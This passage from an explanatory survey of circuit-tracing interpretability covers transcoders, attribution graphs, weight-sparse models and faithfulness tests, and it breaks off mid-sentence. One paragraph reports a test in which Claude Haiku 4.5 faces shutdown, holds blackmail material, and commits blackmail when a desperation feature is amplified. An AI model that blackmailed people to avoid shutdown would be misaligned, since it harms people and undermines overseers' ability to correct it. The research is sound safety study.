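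With a separate transcoder for every layer, the graphs get long, because similar features often activate one another in layer after layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues got a chain of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen features. They use a cross-layer transcoder instead, whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

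a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) a(1) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a(ℓ) is the list of feature strengths, and ŷ(ℓ) is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training minimises the squared prediction error, summed over layers, plus a sparsity penalty that grows with each feature's activation and the length of its decoder. The Copenhagen chain shrinks to a group of features in layer 1. The researchers report an average path from input to output of 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with separate ones.

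Anthropic researchers trained cross-layer transcoders for a small 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the company's lightweight commercial model at the time. The largest transcoder for the small model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token and a reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token and an error of about 21.7 per cent.

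### Building an attribution graph

Substituting the transcoder's predictions for all the MLP outputs gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of test prompts. This figure excludes the easiest predictions, because the researchers kept only prompts that the original got right with less than 80 per cent confidence. Still, a replacement that disagrees with the original half the time is an unreliable basis for explaining it. Small errors in early layers also grow as they pass through later ones.

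For each prompt, the researchers therefore build a local replacement model. They run the original model and add an error term wherever the transcoder's prediction differs from the original's value. They also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their values from that run. These steps guarantee that the local model gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

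Freezing makes the effect of each feature on the input of every later feature linear. The edge from a source feature *s* to a target feature *t* is:

edge = activation of s × w(s→t)

The weight w(s→t) is the sum of the contributions from all direct routes between the source's decoder and the target's encoder, through the residual stream and the OV circuits of attention heads. In a made-up example, a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 3. One head attends from the last token to "Dallas" with a weight of 0.4, and its OV circuit maps the feature's decoder vector to a vector whose dot product with the target's encoder is 0.5. If this is the only route, the weight is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and the edge is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. All the edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold.

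The graph also has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the likely outputs and the error terms. Error nodes affect other nodes but have no inputs, so a path traced backward ends when it reaches one.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which nodes to keep, the researchers take the absolute values of the edges and scale those into each node to add up to 1. They put the results in a matrix A and compute the influence of every node on every other along paths of any length:

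B = A + A² + A³ + …

If feature X supplies 0.7 of the input to the output node, and feature Z supplies half of the input to X, then Z has an influence of 0.35 on the output node through X. Pruning removes the nodes and edges with little influence on the output. It typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and reduces the behaviour explained by 20 per cent. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features still in the graph. On one acronym prompt, pruning from 236 nodes to 55 lowered this score from 0.87 to 0.70. The researchers then group features with similar roles into "supernodes" by hand.

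The finished graph is a hypothesis about the original model, which researchers test by changing features in that model. They multiply a feature's activation by some factor, often −1, and write the altered contribution into the MLP outputs over a range of layers. Nothing else about the MLP outputs can change within that range, so direct effects there automatically agree with the graph, and only effects in later layers can contradict it. The effect on the model's answer is the most informative because it doesn't depend on how the transcoder divides the model's computation into features.

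Across many pairs of features, the earlier feature's influence on the later one in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the earlier feature. Predictions of a change's effects were reasonably good a few layers after the change but much worse many layers later.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might first infer that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised the answer from similar sentences. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, built an attribution graph to find out.

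They looked at the texts that activated each feature and sorted the features into groups. Some fired on the word "capital", others stood for Texas, and others promoted particular outputs, such as the name of any capital or the word "Austin". The simplified graph has these paths:

- "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features.
- "Capital" features activate "say a capital" features.
- The "Texas" and "say a capital" features together promote "say Austin" features, which raise the logit of "Austin".
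- A shortcut runs from Dallas to Austin without going through Texas.

The graph predicts that the first two paths can be disrupted separately. The researchers checked this by inhibiting one group of features at a time in the original model. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but hardly changed "Texas". When they inhibited the "say a capital" features, the model gave completions that weren't capitals.

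Next, they built a graph for the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". It had the same shape, with California features where the first graph had Texas features. They went back to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and switched on the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

This swap is the best evidence for the intermediate step. A memorised link between the Dallas sentence and "Austin" would not explain why the California features produce California's capital. The researchers also chose their feature labels and groups before measuring any effects. They repeated the swap with other places, which took a stronger intervention when the place was not a US state. The experiments don't establish how much of the answer normally comes through the Texas features and how much through the shortcut, since both are active at once.

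Lindsey and colleagues traced circuits for planning rhymes, for addition, and for declining harmful requests and questions about unknown people. They present these cases as existence proofs. They estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of the mechanism. In an outside replication, *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, Goodfire found that cross-layer transcoders uncover interesting structure but may break a mechanism down differently from other sparse methods.

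Error nodes account for some of the failures. When a user scrambled the spelling of a request for malware, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace what had activated the features behind the refusal. A graph also leaves out inactive features, even when the model's answer depends on a feature having been suppressed. To find these inactive features, the researchers compare two prompts and look for features active on only one.

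### Explaining where heads attend

The largest gap in these graphs comes from freezing the attention patterns. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but not why the model attended there. It omits the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt", which is what makes this induction. The 2021 analysis of tiny models could explain that match, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method could be called a regression here.

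In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues added an explanation of the attention scores. Queries and keys are linear in the residual stream, so if the stream at each position is a sum of features, a head's score splits into one term for every pair of features:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (vᵢᵀ W_QK uⱼ) + terms for biases and errors

Here aᵢ and vᵢ are the strength and direction of a feature at the destination, and bⱼ and uⱼ are those of a feature at the source. If a "Mary" feature has strength 2 at the destination, a "token after Mary" feature has strength 3 at the source, and the head's QK circuit gives 0.5 for the pair, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score.

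Researchers also need to know which heads carry a given edge. The number of possible chains of heads between two transcoder features grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers, so that each edge passes through at most one head at a time. However, this makes effects through MLP layers nonlinear again, a problem that transcoders had solved.

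In the Aunt Sally prompt, the heads that carried "Sally" to the end responded to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from the keys of those heads, the model gave generic aunt names instead of "Sally". The intervention required changing roughly 3 to 10 per cent of all heads, but fewer than half as many when the researchers froze the other heads' attention, which suggests that other heads had been compensating.

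An earlier set of heads had marked "Sally" as coming after "Aunt". In the textbook account, a previous-token head does this purely by position. In Haiku, a match between a first name and a title such as "Aunt" or "Mr." contributed most to the score. The analysis leaves out positional information, though, so position may still matter.

The method also revealed mechanisms the researchers hadn't expected. When Haiku was asked whether a banana is yellow, it used two sets of heads. One set attended from the colour to "banana" when the two fitted together, and the other did so when they clashed. Haiku didn't seem to recall the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question. Replacing the "yellow" feature with "red" in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23".

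On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the heads attended to the option that carried a "correct answer" feature, and moving that feature to another option changed the model's choice. The graph was now more complete, but error nodes still hid much of how the model had identified 1945 as correct, which was the hardest part of the question.

The breakdown applies to the score before the softmax, so researchers have to look by hand for cases where a head attends to one token because the scores of the others are low. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the space that queries and keys share into a few low-rank parts that people can interpret. In April, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced that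 circuit tracing with attention had reached a wider group of researchers through the website Neuronpedia.

### Matching the output by a different mechanism

A transcoder learns to predict what an MLP layer outputs, and many different computations can give the same output. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows how this can go wrong even in a single layer. The layer computes the absolute value of each number in its input, which takes two neurons per number:

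|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A transcoder trained on random inputs found this solution. Olah then changed the training data so that 5 per cent of it was the single point (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder learned an extra feature that fired on that point and produced the whole output for it. The original layer has no such feature, but the sparsity penalty favours adding one because it handles the point with one active feature instead of three.

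The output at that point is right, but the two mechanisms respond differently to small changes in the input. If the first number rises slightly, the absolute-value layer raises only its first output, while the memorised feature raises the first three together. Their Jacobians, the matrices of these sensitivities, therefore differ. When Olah penalised that difference during training, the memorised feature disappeared, though some of the other features became slightly mixed. He describes the work as very preliminary and doubts that a perfect match would be desirable in a real model, where superposition blurs the Jacobian.

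Cross-layer transcoders have more room to diverge because an early feature can write directly to late layers. A February 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, tests this on a hand-built network with two layers. (The conference ICML lists the work under the same title.) Its inputs a, b, c and d are each +1 or −1, and it checks whether a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer has four neurons:

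ReLU(a − b − 1), ReLU(b − a − 1), ReLU(c − d − 1), ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer adds the first layer's outputs, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU. If a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, the first layer gives 1, 0, 1 and 0, and the second gives 1. If c and d are equal, the sum is at most 1, so the second layer gives 0.

The cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Eight features in the first layer acted as a lookup table from the inputs to the final answer. A graph built from this transcoder would show the inputs causing the answer directly, even though cutting the connection between the two layers breaks the real network. Separate transcoders for each layer recovered both steps.

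The researchers blame the sparsity penalty, which depends on the length of all of a feature's decoder vectors joined together. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a joint length of √4 = 2, while four separate features that each write one such vector would have a total length of 4. Skipping the intermediate steps therefore reduces the penalty.

They found signs of the same bias in real language models. In GPT-2 small, the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while jointly trained separate transcoders had similar numbers across layers. In the cross-layer graphs for Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, nearly all the contribution to the top output came from the first two layers.

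The two tools can also lead to different conclusions about the same behaviour. Gemma has memorised the MIT software licence, in which "sell" follows "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The separate transcoders had features for lists of present-tense verbs, which also fired on 11 of 20 other texts with such lists and on none of 20 controls. Steering against these features changed "sell" to "selling". This suggests the model combines general grammar with some memorisation. The researchers found no counterpart to these features in the cross-layer transcoder, whose graph looked like pure memorisation.

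Nobody knows the true circuit in Gemma, and the researchers acknowledge that the cross-layer graph could be the right one. Their toy network has only 16 possible inputs, which makes a lookup table unusually easy. They suggest penalising each layer's decoder separately, but a commenter who tried something similar on Qwen 3 saw little difference in how active features were spread across layers.

Ameisen and colleagues had acknowledged the general risk. In the Copenhagen example, the cross-layer graph did not show a back-and-forth between Copenhagen and Denmark features. They respond by testing each mechanism in the original model, which works for steps that appear in the graph but can't reveal missing ones. The objection also weakens the argument that shorter paths favour cross-layer transcoders, since skipping real steps also shortens paths. The Texas step in the Dallas graph is fairly well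 supported, because it appeared despite a bias towards leaving such steps out and the swap confirmed it. The shortcut from Dallas to Austin is more doubtful, because this bias would create that kind of edge.

### Similar features with different effects

Even with an accurate graph, researchers have to interpret each feature, and a feature's usual description can mislead them. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during". Many features seemed to mean "say during", but none was active on all twelve prompts. Each apparently covered only some of the contexts in which the word occurs.

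The connections of a feature can help to tell it apart from others, as with the two "green" features in Anthropic's May 2026 update. To list them for all prompts at once, researchers could use the fixed weight V between two features. But millions of features share the residual stream, so many pairs have large weights by accident and are never active together. The update ranks connections by a corrected weight from *Circuit Tracing*:

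corrected weight = V × average(aₛ aₜ) / average(aₜ)

Here aₛ and aₜ are the activations of the earlier and the later feature. If the two are never active together, the average of their product is zero and the connection disappears. This removes accidental weights, but it also hides real inhibition, where one feature keeps another from becoming active.

In a small test, Anthropic researchers asked Claude Opus 4.7 to pick the feature with a steering effect. Adding the tokens that each feature directly promotes barely improved the correct feature's normalised rank, from 0.457 to 0.446. Also adding the downstream features improved it to 0.355, which is still far from reliable.

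The same researchers studied several features related to desperation in a test where Claude Haiku 4.5 learns that it will soon be shut down and has material for blackmail. The model normally refuses, and it generally recognises that it is being tested. Only one feature had downstream connections that suggested acting on desperation, and strengthening it made the model commit blackmail. The others connected to features about discussing desperation, and strengthening them did not lead to blackmail.

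### Training models with mostly zero weights

Transcoders approximate an already trained model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI instead trained the model itself to be easier to understand. They trained GPT-2-style transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron therefore has only a few input and output connections, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many neurons.

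To measure the result, they wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quote. For each task, a learned mask removed as many nodes as possible while keeping the loss at 0.15, with each removed node fixed at its average activation. A node is far smaller than an attention head. It can be, for example, a single neuron or one dimension of the residual stream or of a head. At any given task loss, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from a dense model that predicted text equally well. Ablating only the circuit's nodes severely damaged performance on the task.

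The circuit for closing quotes has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP layer, one neuron fires on any opening quote, and another activates positively for double quotes and negatively for single quotes. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value. It therefore attends to the opening quote and copies its type to the end of the sequence, where the model predicts the closing quote.

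Another circuit determines whether a list should end in one closing bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Gao and colleagues predicted that this would fail on long lists, because the average falls as the list grows. For illustration, two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 tokens give only 0.05. The full, unpruned model did fail on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting how the full model behaves on new inputs is stronger evidence for a circuit than the circuit's small size.

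*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), another LessWrong post, explains why circuit size is a poor guide. The post mostly reproduces the finding of smaller circuits, using short stories instead of code. But the same pruning method found a circuit for a nonsense task, writing "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. That circuit reached more than 95 per cent accuracy with about 30 nodes, compared with around 10 for choosing the right pronoun. In one pronoun circuit, a head that normally attends to the name attended equally to every token after pruning, so the circuit had lost a crucial part of the original computation.

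The author also pruned a model on sentences with one male and one female name, where the pronoun had to match the gender of the first name. A circuit could succeed by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. When both names had the same gender, the full model got 81 per cent of sentences right, so it must have used the first name. Many pruning runs found circuits that used only the second rule, which always fails on those sentences. These experiments set removed nodes to zero. The author thinks that replacing them with averages, as Gao and colleagues did, might have given more faithful but larger circuits. The criticism applies to the pruning and doesn't settle whether sparse training works. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights instead of pruned circuits, and reports that a substantial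 fraction of the non-zero ones can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

The main obstacle is that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as a dense model of similar ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models, and have had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) tries to avoid the extra computation by decomposing the weights of an existing dense model.

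Gao and colleagues train a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations at each layer. In one test, they changed the quote-type signal in the sparse model from double to single and used a bridge to apply the same change to the dense model, which steeply raised the dense model's probability of closing with a single quote. A similar edit, meant to make the dense model write a colon instead of a new line, had a weaker effect. Because bridging an entire frontier model would take too much compute, they propose training a sparse counterpart only for a narrow behaviour, and name refusal as one candidate.

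## Testing whether a proposed circuit is right

Search methods always return some set of edges, and researchers who expect a particular algorithm can often find heads that seem to carry it out. Researchers therefore need tests that could show a proposed circuit is wrong. The usual test switches off everything outside the circuit and compares the output with the full model's, but a circuit can score well on this test and still be wrong.

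### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues judged their indirect object circuit by three criteria. Let M be the full model and C the circuit. For a set of heads X, F(X) is the average logit difference when every head outside X outputs its average value. C \ K is the circuit without the parts in K.

- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| should be small, so that the circuit alone does about as well as the model.
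- **Completeness:** |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| should be small for every set K of parts from the circuit. Removing the same parts from both should do the same damage.
- **Minimality:** for every part *v*, there should be some set K for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large. Each part must matter, if only after certain others are gone.

Suppose a model has three parts, A, B and D. Either A or B is enough to produce a logit difference of 4, having both adds nothing, and D does nothing at all. Three proposed circuits would score as follows:

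| Proposed circuit | Faithfulness gap | Largest incompleteness | Smallest minimality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| A, B and D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three circuits are perfectly faithful, but only the second is right. If you remove A, the first circuit has nothing left, while the full model still has B and keeps its logit difference of 4. In the second circuit, A passes the minimality test only when K contains B, because otherwise B compensates for the loss of A.

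The real circuit of 26 heads reached 87 per cent of the model's logit difference, falling 0.46 short of 3.56. Completeness was harder to establish because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. The researchers tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers, and the circuit and the model stayed close. They then built sets one head at a time to make the gap between the circuit and the model as large as possible. The gap reached 3.09, nearly as large as the model's original logit difference. Most of these sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation. Every head met the weak requirement for minimality, changing the logit difference by at least 1 per cent of its original value for some choice of K.

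Wang and colleagues also scored a simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers. It was more faithful than the circuit they proposed, with a faithfulness gap of 0.1, but removing random sets or whole classes of heads showed that it was less complete.

The researchers also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If GPT-2 finds the right name by detecting which one occurs twice, repeating the other name should cause errors. They inserted a sentence that repeats Mary's name, such as "Mary had a good day", between the sentence that introduces John and Mary and the one in which John gives something away. The model then gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4 per cent, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the mistake. The researchers concede that someone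 could have found these examples without the circuit.

### Causal scrubbing

The three criteria test whether the right parts are in the circuit, but not whether the researchers have correctly described what those parts do. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2022) proposed a test of both in *Causal Scrubbing*. A hypothesis must state which property of the input each part represents. If a part represents only that property, researchers should be able to swap its activation on one prompt for its activation on any other prompt with the same value of the property. For parts that are irrelevant under the hypothesis, they can use activations from any prompt. If the model performs much worse after these swaps, the hypothesis is wrong or incomplete.

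If the S-inhibition heads sent the name movers only the position to avoid, their output would be interchangeable between two prompts with different names, as long as the repeated name first appeared in the same place. Wang and colleagues in effect made this swap, and the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45, because the heads also send the name to avoid. A faithfulness score would not detect the error in the position-only description, since the same heads are in the circuit under either description.

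The full method applies the swap recursively. If a head reads from three earlier parts, each part gets its own replacement prompt, and so do the parts that feed it. This requires separating every path from input to output. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) note in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes the method impractical. They left it out of their experiments.

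Causal scrubbing also can't distinguish two interpretations that group the prompts the same way. In the Mary and John templates, the two names fill two slots, so John is in the second slot exactly when Mary is in the first. "Avoid the second slot" and "attend to the first slot" therefore allow the same swaps and get the same score. Only prompts with more names could show which interpretation is better.

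### Statistical tests

We need a standard to judge whether a score of 87 per cent is good. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues turned the criteria for a good circuit into statistical tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) and applied them to six circuits. Two came from models that were each compiled directly from a short program, so the true circuit was known. The other four came from earlier work on trained transformers.

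Three of the tests check for properties that an ideal circuit would have. The equivalence test counts the prompts on which the circuit outscores the full model, which should be about half of them. The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the performance of what remains is statistically independent of the full model's, as it should be if the circuit contained everything relevant to the task. The minimality test removes each edge in turn and compares the damage with that from removing an edge on a random path added to the circuit. An edge is unnecessary if removing it does no more damage than removing a random one.

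| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect objects | fail | fail | fail |
| Later years | fail | fail | fail |

A circuit can fail the equivalence test even if its scores are very close to the model's. It would fail, for example, if it scored very slightly higher than the model on 80 of 100 prompts. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the researchers found no significant departure from the ideal, which may be because they used too few prompts. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real departure.

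The failures on minimality are easier to interpret. Shi and colleagues could delete about half the edges in the later-years circuit, and about a fifth of those in the indirect object circuit, without making either circuit less faithful.

The researchers also compared each circuit with 100 random ones. The indirect object and later-years circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90 per cent of the model's edges, so their scores are not due to chance. Removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing an equally large random set of other edges. But for indirect objects and later years, when the researchers swapped in activations from another prompt, corrupting the entire model did less damage than corrupting the circuit alone. This did not happen when they used zeros instead. They concluded that a circuit can't be judged only by the damage from removing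 it.

### How the score depends on the experiment

Miller and colleagues list six choices that affect any such score. Researchers decide how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths, and what to replace the removed activations with. They also choose which token positions to ablate, whether to destroy the correct signal or restore it in a corrupted run, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. No two of the seven earlier studies that Miller and colleagues compared had made the same six choices. When they varied the choices on published circuits, including the one for indirect objects, seemingly minor changes often altered the scores a lot.

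What the circuit has to do depends partly on which values replace the activations outside it. Averages over similar prompts supply the information those prompts share, such as the fact that a name comes next, whereas with zeros the circuit has to supply this information itself. It also matters whether researchers restore activations or corrupt them. If they restore the circuit's activations in a corrupted run, the correct signal can travel from those parts through connections that are not in the circuit. If they corrupt everything outside the circuit in a clean run, edge by edge, the signal has to stay within the circuit.

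The same kind of leak occurs when researchers test nodes instead of edges. Suppose a head sends useful information to five later heads, and the circuit includes only one of those connections. A test that can only keep or remove whole heads will keep all five connections when it keeps the head. Wang and colleagues specified the connections of their circuit but tested it by removing heads.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a circuit's accuracy can depend on which connections are kept in the test. The paper found circuits for copying repeated sequences in five Pythia models, which are open language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each model's core circuit consisted of the connections that appeared under all test conditions. In the largest model, the core got only 12 per cent of answers right when all other connections were blocked.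 Keeping all the other outgoing connections of the same components raised accuracy by 85 percentage points in that model and by 22 points in the smallest.

Averaging across prompts can also hide a circuit's errors. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 3. Both average 2.5, so the circuit appears to match the model perfectly. But the circuit's logit difference is 50 per cent of the model's on the first prompt and 300 per cent on the second. Averaging these percentages instead gives 175 per cent.

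Miller and colleagues noted such swings between prompts in real circuits, and Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, looked for the cause. They measured unfaithfulness as:

U = |1 − (circuit's effect / model's effect)|

An effect here is the change in the output between the corrupted and the clean prompt. Even when Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for every prompt, U varied enormously. For one prompt about verb agreement, U was 0.27 for a circuit with 31 edges and around 80 for a larger one. The extreme values mostly occurred where the model's output barely changed between the two prompts, so that the formula divides by a number close to zero. If the model's effect is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21, U is 20, although the two differ by only 0.2. Wu and colleagues consider this variation largely harmless, but it is still a good reason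 to report the plain difference next to the ratio.

Ratios can also be extreme for a whole set of prompts. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for a circuit of learned features that processes one type of ambiguous sentence in the smallest Pythia model. The circuit favoured the expected continuation far more strongly than the full model did. A circuit for another type of ambiguous sentence in Google's Gemma scored 0.07. Adding features brought the scores slowly and unevenly towards 1.

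### Models with known circuits

These problems would matter less if the score still ranked circuits correctly. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 14 tasks in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*. Ten tasks used InterpBench, a set of small models trained to contain a specified circuit. The other four used pretrained language models with published circuits, including those for identifying indirect objects and predicting later years.

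Each candidate circuit replaced some parts of the known or published circuit with the same number of others, so all candidates for a task were the same size. A candidate's faithfulness score was the KL divergence between its output and the model's on 100 prompts. Each candidate was then tested on another 100 prompts, where an answer was right if it matched the model's or, in the later-years task, if it named a valid later year. A misranking is a pair of candidates in which the one with the better (lower) faithfulness score gives fewer right answers on the new prompts.

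Misrankings occurred on all 14 tasks, even with the mildest replacement, activations from other prompts. Under that replacement, they made up 4 to 8 per cent of candidate pairs for the pretrained models, and 1 to 16 per cent for the others. The errors were more common among circuits that search algorithms had found, as these figures for the pretrained models show:

| Search method | Misranked, activations from other prompts | Misranked, averages | Misranked, zeros |
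|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Learned edge mask | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

A score unrelated to the answers would misrank about half the pairs, apart from ties, so several of these rates are little better than chance. The mistakes often do little harm, however. With activations from other prompts, choosing the wrong circuit lowered agreement by an average of 0.9 to 2 percentage points, depending on the search method.

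Geng and colleagues blame what they call context distortion. Parts inside the circuit still receive input from outside it, and the test replaces that input with something unusual. A circuit can then score well because it works well on the unusual input rather than because it matches what the model normally does. To check this explanation, they took 100 persistent misrankings and restored the model's normal signals on some of the connections outside the two circuits. In 96 cases, they found a restoration that reversed the ranking on both the original prompts and the new ones. In 60 cases, restoring about 5 per cent of the groups of connections was enough.

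This is good evidence that the context affects the ranking, but the search made up to 50 attempts per case, which might overturn some correct rankings too. The study's standard for the "better" circuit is also affected by the same distortion, because Geng and colleagues counted right answers while everything outside the circuit carried activations from other prompts. And KL divergence compares whole distributions, while their standard compares only the top answer, so the two will inevitably disagree in some cases.

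On the new prompts, the known circuits in this study agreed with their models 97 to 100 per cent of the time. The circuits that EAP-IG found averaged 99.7 to 100 per cent, and matched or beat the known circuit on all ten InterpBench tasks. If a different set of edges can reproduce a model's answers better than the circuit built into it, agreement on answers can't establish that a search has found the true circuit.

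### One circuit for several mechanisms

Measuring faithfulness also does not show whether a circuit is really two circuits merged together. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) deliberately mixed two unrelated tasks, addition and entity binding. In entity binding, the model reads which object is in which box and then has to say what one box contains. They used EAP-IG to find circuits with 5 per cent of the edges in Llama 3.1 8B.

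| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| An equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition and entity-binding circuits don't work on each other's task, so the model seems to handle the tasks differently. The mixed circuit is at least as faithful as either, and nothing in its scores suggests that it contains two mechanisms. It shares 15 per cent of its edges with only the addition circuit, 55 per cent with only the entity-binding circuit, and 28 per cent with both.

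The researchers then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the complexity, syntax or subject matter, for example by adding a third person to the Mary and John sentences or using letters instead of names. In GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, they found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it was less faithful than the tested variant's own circuit by more than the estimated noise.

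| Task | Pairs that transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In one case in Qwen, a circuit for recalling the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts but only 0.27 on prompts asking about the eighth. The best evidence for separate mechanisms is the seven pairs of variants in which neither circuit transfers to the other's prompts. Transfer in only one direction is harder to interpret, because one variant may need everything the other needs and something more.

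As a remedy, Rai and colleagues group the prompts by which edges matter for each one, then search for a circuit within each group. In all seven of the clearest cases, this mostly kept the two variants in separate groups. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits were not consistently more distinct than those from random groups.

### Why repeated searches disagree

Makou and colleagues tested whether a difference between two circuits means that their mechanisms also differ. They kept the task the same and changed only how common the words were. Their models had to continue a repeated sequence, such as A B C D … A B C, where the letters stand for unrelated words. They drew the words from four frequency bands, plus a control group that mixed them as in ordinary text. They ran ACDC three times for each of the five conditions in each of the five models, which gave 75 circuits.

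Edges that appeared in the circuit for only one band were useful for all of them, even though the circuits looked specialised. In every model, two circuits for the same band shared slightly more edges than two circuits for different bands, and in the four larger models, circuits for rare words were larger. But when the researchers added edges specific to one band to the shared core, accuracy on the other bands rose 81 to 97 per cent as much as accuracy on that band. In the four larger models, edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover almost all of the full circuit's accuracy. When the researchers swapped the internal state at the last position between bands in these models, the output followed the swapped state at least 94 per cent of the time.

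Much of the difference between circuits came from the search. In the largest model, only 21 to 27 per cent of the edges for a given band appeared in all three runs of the search, although the three circuits performed almost equally well. To check that their tests could detect real specialisation, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the tests found the difference. The researchers did not examine individual token positions or features inside components, where the bands might still differ.

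Their results fit those of Rai and colleagues better than the titles suggest. Copying a repeated sequence was the only task on which every pair of variants transferred both ways. The two studies show that a circuit can contain several mechanisms and that the same mechanism can yield several circuits, so researchers can't count mechanisms by counting circuits. Even if two proposed refusal circuits overlapped little, that would not show that a model has two ways of refusing.

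Wu and colleagues trace part of the disagreement between runs to EAP-IG's use of an average gradient, which it multiplies by the total change in an activation *a*. Their alternative multiplies the gradient *g* at each step from the corrupted to the clean prompt by the change during that step:

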